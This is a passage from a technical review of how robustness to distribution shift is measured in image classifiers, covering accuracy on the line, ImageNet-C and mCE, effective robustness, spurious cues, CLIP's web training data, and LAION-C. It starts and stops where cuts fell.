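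$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how far the classifier's weights point in the direction of the shift. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, so the second term is only on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. All the classifiers therefore lie close to one line, however they were trained.

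This also indicates when we should not expect a line. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose $\Delta$ to hurt particular ones, which is why clean accuracy predicts adversarial robustness poorly. Pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$ and so lift a network above the line. A shift can also make pictures vary more in some directions than others, in which case the formula no longer applies.

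### Gaussian noise and a new hospital

CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption, tests that last case. *Accuracy on the Line* reports an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 for eight of the corruptions, including fog, snow, frost and defocus blur. Several others show no linear trend. Gaussian noise has one of the worst fits, with an $R^2$ of 0.44.

In photographs, neighboring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. Gaussian noise alters each pixel independently, so it changes the shape of the data's covariance as well as its scale. When Miller and his colleagues instead used noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This is good support for the explanation, though it concerns only one corruption.

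For every corruption, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy was closer to a straight line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, though the paper does not establish why. ImageNet-C is therefore the safer of the two for controlling for clean accuracy by fitting a trend. On CIFAR-10-C, fitting a separate trend for each corruption would mean subtracting a good prediction for fog and a poor one for Gaussian noise.

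Outside corruptions, clean accuracy most clearly fails to predict accuracy under shift on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Classifiers decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumor, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Among models that were right on 95 percent of images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 percent, the level of random guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make the two accuracies more closely related.

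A fitted trend is of little use when it is flat, because it predicts the same accuracy under shift for every model. The controlled score subtracts that prediction from each model's actual accuracy under shift, so it ranks the models in the same order as the absolute score.

### Robustness methods that leave the line

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the idea that only clean accuracy matters. They were replying mainly to the first version of the study by Taori and colleagues, which they read as showing that higher clean accuracy and pretraining help under natural shifts, while other methods do not. To test this they built four new datasets:

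- ImageNet-R, the set of renditions on which Taori and colleagues also tested their models, has 30,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet categories.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs from Flickr that are blurred without any simulation.
- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shops in 20 categories, such as bakeries and banks. Networks train on North American pictures taken in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set then changes only the year, the camera or the country.
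- DeepFashion Remixed has pictures of clothing, and its test sets change the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.

They tried larger networks, pretraining on about ten times as much labeled data, data augmentation and self-attention, which helps a network relate distant parts of a picture. The results for ImageNet classifiers are below, as percentages. All the networks except the last are versions of ResNet-50.

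| Network | Clean error | mCE | Error on renditions | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Pretraining on more labeled data | 22.4 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 54.8 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 22.4 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 56.5 |
| Stylized pictures | 25.4 | 69.3 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
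| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 | 68.6 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 |

DeepAugment with AugMix slightly raises clean error but lowers error by 10.7 points on renditions and 7 points on real blur, so clean accuracy can't explain either gain. The result on renditions also shows that training on artificially altered pictures can help with natural ones, which the earlier study had given reason to doubt.

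The evidence from real blur is modest. On ImageNet-C's four types of simulated blur, the same network's average error falls from 65 percent to 45, almost three times the 7-point gain on real blur. The real-blur test also has only 1,000 pictures, so each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 7-point gain is too large to put down to chance, but the 2-point gains from self-attention and stylized pictures could easily be luck.

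Hendrycks and colleagues write that all four kinds of method improve performance on ImageNet-C "far beyond" what their effect on clean accuracy predicts. This claim holds better for some methods than for others. The trend line worked out earlier from the 2020 data predicts that ResNet-152's higher clean accuracy alone would lower mCE by between 5 and 6 points. mCE actually fell by 7.4, a difference within the ordinary scatter of models around the line. For pretraining, the line predicts a drop of about 4 points, but mCE fell by 11. For DeepAugment with AugMix, it predicts a very slight rise, but mCE fell by 23.

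On the other two datasets, the methods did little to improve accuracy under shift. Networks trained on pictures of North American shops had an error rate of about 27 percent on similar pictures, about 28 percent on pictures from a different year or camera, and 57 percent on pictures of shops in France. The best method, AugMix, reduced the error rate on French shops only to 55 percent. On the clothing pictures, scores under shift rose when in-distribution scores did, and the paper concludes that "only IID [in-distribution] performance matters" there.

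In the paper's figures, clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift well for clothing but not for corruptions. Across nine networks on DeepFashion Remixed, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores is 0.94. Across nine versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, excluding adversarial training, the correlation between clean error and mCE is about zero.

But the correlation depends heavily on which models one includes. The clean errors of those nine ResNet-50s are all within 3 points of each other. Adding the adversarially trained network, whose clean error is far higher, raises the correlation from zero to 0.81. The models in *Accuracy on the Line* range from linear classifiers that work directly on pixels to the best networks of the time. So a line can fit thousands of models almost perfectly and still be of little help in choosing among a few good ones.

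The two papers also make claims about different models. The line describes conventionally trained models, while most of the ResNet-50s in the table had some special training. *Accuracy on the Line* accepts that models trained with such methods might rise above the trend, but cites earlier work in which a wide range of the methods failed to achieve this on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or the satellite pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that clean accuracy is a strong predictor but say that it is "not decisive." The remaining dispute is mostly about how many shifts are like renditions and blur, where some methods help a lot, and how many are like the shops in France.

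This affects which score to use. Controlling for clean accuracy separates DeepAugment from a merely larger network on ImageNet-C, but it would leave almost nothing to report on the clothing pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend testing methods on several shifts, and ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

### Robustness that disappears during fine-tuning

Networks can also be above the line for only part of their training. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* followed pretrained networks through fine-tuning, which trains them further for a particular task. Networks pretrained on larger datasets had positive effective robustness partway through, but it had vanished by the time training converged (when further training changed little). Effective robustness was higher when the dataset was larger, more diverse or made up of more difficult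 examples.

The networks that rose above the line correctly classified 10 percent of the examples that every other model in the collection got wrong. This is unusual. One explanation for linear trends, from Mania and Sra, depends on models making similar mistakes, so that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. The networks above the line have probably learned something different from the other models, and fine-tuning seems to erase it.

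The finished networks in *Accuracy on the Line* are mostly consistent with this. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or the satellite pictures, networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on both test sets but lay on the same line as networks trained from scratch. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning lay on a different line, with a smaller drop in accuracy between the original test set and CIFAR-10.2. The wildlife photographs are an exception, because the fine-tuned networks stayed on a separate line. Miller and his colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may help with unfamiliar camera positions, whereas satellite pictures are always taken from directly above.

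Fine-tuning as little as possible is not necessarily the best choice. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning. Training only a final layer on top of the pretrained network gave the lowest average out-of-distribution robustness, 61 percent, and updating the whole network gave the highest, 73 percent. Effective robustness instead measures distance from a fitted trend, so it can fall while these percentages rise.

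All of this evidence concerns changes in the source or type of the pictures. It does not show that robustness to noise or fog fades in the same way.

### When higher clean accuracy means lower accuracy under shift

In every case discussed so far, higher clean accuracy either helps under shift or makes little difference. Theorists already knew that, in the worst case, it could also go with lower accuracy under shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that this happens in practice on several real datasets.

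The usual mechanism is a spurious correlation, in which a feature goes along with the correct label in the training data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels. If most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, the model can do well by using the ground as its cue.

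Suppose the background matches the animal in 95 percent of clean pictures. One classifier uses only the animal's shape and is right 85 percent of the time, whatever the background. A second uses the background for a random half of the pictures and shape for the rest, and a third uses only the background. All three are then tested on two shifted sets. The background matches the animal in 90 percent of pictures in the first set and 25 percent in the second, which might come from farms in dry country and zoos with lawns.

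| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Background matches in 90% | Background matches in 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half shape, half background | 90% | 87.5% | 55% |
| Background only | 95% | 90% | 25% |

On the first shifted set, the classifiers with higher clean accuracy are also more accurate under shift. On the second, each point of clean accuracy gained by using the background lowers accuracy under shift by six points. The relationship reverses when the background becomes a less reliable cue than shape, which happens here when it matches in fewer than 85 percent of pictures. Above that level, a model that relies on the background still does well.

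In the mathematical model above, the cue would be a component of $\mu$ that the shift reverses. Classifiers that give it more weight have higher clean accuracy and lower accuracy under shift, so the differences between classifiers are no longer only small and random.

The three classifiers in the example lie on a straight line in each column, so a trend fitted to all of them would give each an effective robustness of zero. On the second shifted set, that would hide the fact that the shape-only classifier is right more than three times as often as the background-only one. A researcher could fit the trend only to ordinary classifiers that rely on the background, and the shape-only classifier might then stand out, but the researcher would have to know in advance which models use the background, which isn't necessary for computing the absolute score.

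*Accuracy on the Line* points out that if accuracy under shift rises with clean accuracy, researchers can find the best model for the shifted data by choosing the best one on the clean test. Teney and colleagues warn that many studies routinely choose models this way, and will miss the best models under shift where the correlation is negative. These studies could easily conclude that no inverse relationship exists, because they have discarded the models that would reveal it.

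Even without misleading cues, wrong labels in the training data can cause a negative trend, in which models that are more accurate on clean pictures are less accurate under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when pictures also contain nuisance features, which are details that have no bearing on the right answer. To reproduce a wrong label, a classifier has to give weight to details that happen to distinguish that picture from others. Those details may do little harm on ordinary test pictures, but if a shift makes them larger, the same weights produce errors. The negative trend can then appear if the models that fit the training data most closely are also the most accurate on clean pictures. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error under shift of a linear classifier in these conditions.

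Corruptions seem less likely to produce a strong inverse trend, since fog does not change a cow's background from grass to sand. But noise and blur can obscure texture, a cue that many image networks rely on heavily. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that training ResNet-50 on stylized pictures, which makes texture less useful, raises its clean error by 1.5 points and lowers its mCE by 7.4. This is a small example of the trade-off Teney and colleagues describe, although across ordinary networks clean and corrupted accuracy still rise together.

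### Do the benchmarks test for misleading cues?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets in a testing suite called DomainBed. Careful ordinary training generally did as well as the best methods designed to prevent reliance on misleading cues. If such reliance is common, those methods should have done better than ordinary training.

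Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that misleading cues can seem unimportant in practice because of flaws in the benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts don't penalize a model for using misleading cues. The first shifted set of cows and camels is misspecified in this sense, because the classifier that uses only the background does best.

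They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on such cues. In the cow and camel example, the condition is that the background must match in fewer than 85 percent of pictures. They also prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows a strong positive line can't be a good test for this reliance. They checked widely used datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and most showed the line. They list a few datasets that meet the conditions and suggest that designers look for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

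Stanford HAI describes a set of chest X-rays, studied in 2019, in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on similar X-rays but misses patients who haven't been treated yet. If a second hospital's test set shows tubes just as often, the model will do well there too, and accuracy on the line will seem to hold.

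The argument is convincing about what a positive line can't establish, but less so about what a missing line shows. According to Stanford HAI, the paper recommends that researchers favor benchmarks without accuracy on the line. But the line can disappear for reasons other than a misleading cue. It is weak for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, where the noise changed the pattern of variation between pixels, which doesn't require a misleading cue. On Camelyon17, Miller and his colleagues suspected that many near-identical images from the same slide might be partly responsible. A missing line is a reason to investigate a benchmark, but a clearly negative line is much better evidence of a misleading cue.

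Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. Next year's satellite images are the right test of whether a classifier will cope with them, even if every model's accuracy on them is what its clean accuracy predicts. Likewise, ImageNet-C rarely reveals that a network relies on grass in the background, but this is not a flaw because the benchmark is meant to test robustness to corruptions.

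Many natural shifts show a positive trend between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift, but this doesn't show that harmful cues are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the trend can result from averaging over very different pictures. For example, a new model could lower accuracy from 80 to 75 percent on 55 percent of the pictures but raise it from 50 to 70 percent on the rest. Overall accuracy would rise from 66.5 to about 72.8 percent, although the new model is worse on most of the test set.

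*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for pictures on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, with correlations between in-distribution and shifted accuracy as low as −0.9. Some of the subsets contained more than half of the shifted pictures. The paper reports that the pictures in these subsets have recognizable features in common. This matters because a search for negative correlations is bound to find some by chance, and arbitrary subsets would mean little. The subsets are also not just the hardest pictures, on which the correlation is always near zero.

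MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital that chose its model by average accuracy would have chosen a worse one for those patients.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar weakness in programs that estimate a model's accuracy on new data. These programs fail when the new data consists of subgroups in which a misleading cue is strongly tied to the label. When the researchers instead divided a set of pictures by category, which creates subgroups without strong misleading cues, the estimates ranked models reasonably well, with an average rank correlation across five programs of between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the category. Subtracting a model's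 expected accuracy under shift from its actual accuracy raises the same problem, because a single trend fitted to the whole test set can be too high for some groups of pictures and too low for others.

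## Which accuracy to control for when models train on web data

Controlling a robustness score for accuracy requires measuring how well a model does on pictures like those it trained on. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the ImageNet test set is the obvious choice. But many current models train on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, and researchers haven't agreed on a test set that represents those pictures. Most still use ImageNet, and that choice can determine which model looks more robust.

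### CLIP's lead over ImageNet classifiers

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it to match 400 million web pictures to their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the best-fitting name from a list of categories supplied by the user. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples. OpenAI's announcement reports that CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled pictures.

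In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ImageNet classifiers on seven natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. With ImageNet accuracy as the reference, every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet classifiers, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift shrank by up to 75 percent. This was striking because robustness methods had achieved very little on several of these sets.

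Another experiment in the paper shows how strongly effective robustness depends on the reference accuracy. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labels. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2 to 85.4 percent, but its average accuracy under shift fell slightly. It lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and made a clear gain only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. Almost all of the effective robustness disappeared, mainly because the higher ImageNet accuracy raised the accuracy that the trend predicted under shift.

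The new classifier may have learned cues that work only on ImageNet. Alternatively, zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy may have understated its ability on ordinary pictures, because CLIP had never trained for that test, so the accuracy predicted from the trend was too low. Radford and colleagues say they have no confident answer.

Part of CLIP's lead also came from category names. One of the video sets has a category for people, which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet classifier's prediction of "baseball player," "bridegroom" or "scuba diver" counts as correct there. CLIP can use the word "person" instead. Using each test set's own category names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points.

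### The verdict changes with the reference test set

Suppose one model trains on ImageNet and another on web pictures, and both label 55 percent of a set of new photographs correctly. The ImageNet model scores 70 percent on the ImageNet test set and 50 percent on a test set of web pictures. The web model scores 60 percent on both. With ImageNet as the reference, the ImageNet model loses 15 points on the new photographs and the web model loses 5. With web pictures as the reference, the web model still loses 5 points, but the ImageNet model gains 5. Each model looks more robust than the other when the reference test set comes from the same source as the other's training data.

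*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, by Zhouxing Shi and six colleagues, found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on the captioned photographs of YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models' line was higher nearly everywhere when they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher when they plotted it against accuracy on YFCC pictures.

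YFCC has no category labels, so Shi and colleagues built a test set from pictures whose tags matched exactly one ImageNet category. They set aside 50 pictures for each category that had at least 100, which gave them 22,550 pictures in 451 categories. They built a similar set from LAION, a very large public collection of captioned web pictures. A program assigned the labels in both sets, so some are probably wrong.

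Their solution is to control for both accuracies at once. Let $x_1$ be a model's accuracy on the ImageNet test set and $x_2$ its accuracy on the web test set. The expected accuracy under shift, $\beta$, is then

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x_1,x_2) = w_1\operatorname{logit}(x_1) + w_2\operatorname{logit}(x_2) + b,$$

and effective robustness is again the model's actual accuracy under shift minus $\beta$. The original method fits a line, and this one fits a plane. For each comparison, Shi and colleagues estimated $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ from more than 100 models, some trained on as little as 5 percent of a dataset and others on mixtures of two.

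The table compares the two methods for ImageNet models and models trained on 15 million LAION images. The last two columns give the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of the 14 models trained only on LAION.

| Shifted test set | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, both references | LAION models, ImageNet only | LAION models, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
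| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | | | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The fit includes models of every kind, so the ImageNet models average −5.1 points when ImageNet is the only reference. The gap between the two groups is therefore about 11 points, and it almost disappears when both references are used. The gap for YFCC likewise shrinks from about 4 points to less than 1. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models do not have higher effective robustness than standard classifiers.

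This result is partly built into the method. A model that does unusually well on LAION images for its ImageNet accuracy has very likely trained on LAION. The two accuracies together therefore roughly indicate which data each model used, so controlling for both can remove most of the measured benefit of training on LAION. The LAION models' scores are also measured against a plane that was fitted partly to those same models.

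Models not used in the fit provide a better test. For OpenCLIP models trained on the much larger LAION-400M, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points with ImageNet as the only reference to 1.3 with two reference accuracies. These models were still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R, but the two accuracies predict most of what had looked like exceptional robustness.

To find out whether CLIP's training method itself improves robustness, one should remove the effect of the training data. That adjustment would hide the benefit of the data, so someone deciding whether to train on web pictures should not make it.

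The method also requires knowing what every model trained on. OpenAI kept CLIP's training set private, so nobody outside the company can build a matching test set for the original CLIP. Shi and colleagues add that the training distribution is unclear for a model made by averaging the weights of two others. The two methods can rank models differently even when the models trained on the same data, so Shi and colleagues don't recommend replacing the single reference for those comparisons.

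### Pictures or captions?

Controlling for training data makes most sense if the data explains CLIP's lead. Alex Fang and colleagues tested this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, with ImageNet as the reference. Earlier work had ruled out the size of the training set as the explanation, which left the kind of pictures, the captions, the prompts used to name categories, and the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes).

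To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained some networks on this text and others on the category labels of the same pictures. Both kinds followed roughly the same trend under distribution shift, and neither came close to CLIP's effective robustness. Starting training with CLIP's trained language network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. But the networks trained on captions reached only about 31 percent accuracy on ImageNet, so this experiment alone is weak evidence about models as accurate as CLIP.

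They also tried the reverse, keeping web pictures but removing nearly all the language. They trained a network on YFCC-15M pictures without captions, then trained it further to classify the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained exactly one category name. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two had similar effective robustness, so captions seem to matter mainly because they let people assemble varied training sets without labeling each picture.

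Changing the prompts sometimes increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Fang and colleagues could produce the same increase by mixing the model's answers with random guesses, so the prompts don't explain CLIP's lead.

Web datasets also differ from one another. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models trained on LAION and those trained on OpenAI's collection follow different trends for visual factors such as shape and pattern, and that neither source is always better. A reference test set drawn from LAION may therefore be a poor substitute for one drawn from a private collection.

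### Similar pictures and familiar styles

One possible explanation for CLIP's lead is that its web training data contains copies of the test images. Radford and colleagues checked 35 test datasets for overlap with CLIP's training set. The median overlap was 2.2 percent, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Pictures can also be very similar without being copies. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied this with ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. They removed the roughly 8.3 million LAION pictures that were more similar to a test drawing than any ImageNet training picture was, then retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. The ImageNet trend predicts only about 14 percent for a model with the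 same ImageNet accuracy, so the retrained CLIP was still about 30 points above the trend.

But removing the closest matches left many other drawings and paintings in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and applied it to one of the pruned collections from the 2023 study. At least 6.4 percent of its 187 million pictures, or about 12 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet's training pictures. CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when they trained it on 57 million web pictures the classifier had identified as photographs. They conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization."

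These findings are compatible. CLIP benefits from training on millions of other drawings, even if it doesn't need a near-copy of a particular one. This also complicates controlling for two accuracies, because the LAION test set probably contains renditions too. Controlling for accuracy on that set therefore partly means subtracting accuracy on renditions from accuracy on renditions.

### Does ImageNet-C still test unfamiliar inputs?

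Fog, blur and compression raise the same problem, because they are common in web pictures. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C as a replacement for ImageNet-C, with six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures with matching colors. The others shift strips of the picture sideways like a digital glitch, redraw it in short vertical lines, scatter geometric shapes over it, cover it with small patches from other pictures, or lighten and darken alternate squares. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and models choose among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair.

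The LAION-C paper gives three reasons to think that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. Searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions easily turns up similar pictures. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, based on features that a network extracts, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Models are also less accurate on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence by itself, since a distortion can lower accuracy simply by destroying the information needed to recognize the object.

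To check for that, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on LAION-C's distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57 to 88 percent, so the distorted images must still contain much of the information. They also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table gives some of the results, in percent. Clean accuracy is measured on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

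| Model or observer | Clean accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model tested | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, pretrained on LAION | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32, pretrained on LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50, with a newer training recipe | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 54.1 |
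| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 50.2 |
| Best human observer | not given | 55.2 |
| Average human observer | not given | 47.0 |

The best models did far better than the best human on pictures covered with shapes or patches and on the checkerboard. The best human was slightly ahead on mosaics and glitched pictures. At the highest intensity, the patches cover more than 90 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then identify it from the background. So models that are more accurate than people don't necessarily recognize objects as people do.

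LAION-C's main score is an absolute measure, the average accuracy over distortions and intensities. The paper lists clean accuracy beside this score but doesn't adjust for it. The two have a correlation of about 0.95 across the 16 image classifiers in the full results. So although LAION-C reduces the familiarity problem, it doesn't show how much of a high score comes from general accuracy.

The comparison at nearly equal clean accuracy is more informative. The two ViT-B networks differ by 0.1 points on clean images, but the one pretrained on LAION is almost 11 points worse on LAION-C. That network also uses coarser image patches, which may explain the gap, but the comparison provides no evidence that web pretraining helps with unfamiliar distortions.

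### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures complicate the choice of reference in another way, because they can answer some questions without the picture. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B answers 88.4 percent of questions correctly with clean pictures and about 40 percent with none. It would still score about 40 percent if a corruption made every picture useless. Saxena and colleagues therefore report a drop-based score that divides by the 48 points the pictures add, instead of by clean accuracy.

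That reference can be very small. For the same model on MMMU-Pro, it is 7.1 points. The test used 532 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. Dividing by such a small and uncertain difference can make the score change a lot by chance.

Their results only partly fit the idea that ImageNet-C's corruptions have become familiar. Models often performed well under severe noise and compression, while artifacts from enlarging pictures lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity. But elastic stretching and frosted-glass blur, both part of ImageNet-C, were also among the most damaging. Even mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for severe darkening. So parts of ImageNet-C are still hard for these models, whether or not similar pictures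 appear in their training data.

Other 2026 work also uses ImageNet-C's kinds of corruption. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts them into a fixed test for models that handle images and text. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) adds three types of noise and controls for accuracy by scoring each model on how much its performance changes from the uncorrupted level. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. If that is common among vision-language models, a trend fitted to accuracy would account for less of the variation in their robustness.

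### What each kind of score can still measure

For models trained on web data, a robustness score that controls for accuracy is ambiguous unless it specifies which accuracy. OpenCLIP's effective robustness, its advantage over what accuracy predicts, is 22.6 points when controlling for ImageNet accuracy alone and 1.3 points when also controlling for accuracy on web images from LAION. Both figures are valid. If a model's training data is secret, only the first kind of comparison is possible.

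An absolute score avoids choosing which accuracy to control for, but it may measure the model's familiarity with the test corruptions, which matters when a user's conditions are new. CLIP correctly labels only 88 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test set, fewer than a simple classifier working directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar pictures in CLIP's training data, and they call it "a naive assumption" that a large enough training set will make all data familiar.

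Familiarity can also change which of two models ranks higher. Among 40 models that do reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C is 0.66, so the two tests rank about one in six pairs of models in opposite orders.

Controlling for clean accuracy does not remove the effect of familiarity with the test distortions. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their network on LAION-C's distortions, its accuracy on them rose by about 30 points, while its clean accuracy on the 16 categories fell from 99.8 to 99.2 percent. Both an absolute and a controlled score would show a large gain in robustness, although the network had trained on the test distortions.

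## How reporting practice changed from 2018 to 2026

Relative mCE, which controls for clean accuracy, was a secondary score from the beginning, and some researchers were still reporting it in 2023. Effective robustness, a newer score that also controls for clean accuracy, came into use after 2020, mostly in work on CLIP and similar models. Papers and leaderboards from the period therefore only partly support the view that researchers used to control for clean accuracy and later switched to absolute scores.

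### A second score from the start

In the July 2018 draft of the ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich define mCE first and then add relative mCE as "a more nuanced corruption robustness measure." The main results table lists each network's clean error, mCE and score on every corruption, while relative mCE appears in a graph. The 2019 version keeps this arrangement. Hendrycks and Dietterich did, however, rely on relative mCE for their claim that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

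They mostly used mCE to judge individual methods. In one experiment from the 2018 draft, they trained a ResNet-50 further on pictures with equalized contrast. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5 percent, which they counted as a success. Clean error fell by only 0.3 points, and the trend among ordinary networks suggests this would explain less than one point of the drop in mCE. In another experiment, they removed noise from the pictures before classifying them, and mCE rose to 82.1 percent because denoising slightly blurred pictures that had no noise. They discussed both results without giving relative mCE.

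Hendrycks and Dietterich also never defined an accuracy-controlled version of their stability score for ImageNet-P, the set of gradually changing pictures. They wrote in their 2019 paper that they "did not find any natural formulation."

Hendrycks and Dietterich also rank methods by mCE on the public leaderboard for ImageNet-C. The project page, last updated in August 2022, has no column for relative mCE and links to a spreadsheet that explains only how to calculate mCE. But they accept only ResNet-50 networks on the leaderboard. They note that other networks can do better, such as a ResNeXt-101 that has an mCE of 62.2 percent without special robustness training. That score would have placed third among the ten entries.

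Fixing the architecture already controls for much of the difference in clean accuracy, so adjusting for the rest hardly changes the ranking. One can estimate an entry's unnormalized error on corrupted images from its mCE by assuming the standard ResNet-50's ratio of error to mCE (61.0 to 76.7). Subtracting the entry's clean error then gives its estimated drop. Ranking by this drop instead of mCE keeps 42 of the 45 pairs of entries in the same order, and the entries in each of the other three pairs are within about a point of each other. DeepAugment with AugMix and the standard ResNet-50 remain first and last, respectively.

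mCE becomes a problem when people use it to compare networks that differ in architecture, size and training data. The leaderboard's use of mCE wasn't a decision to ignore clean accuracy.

### What papers reported

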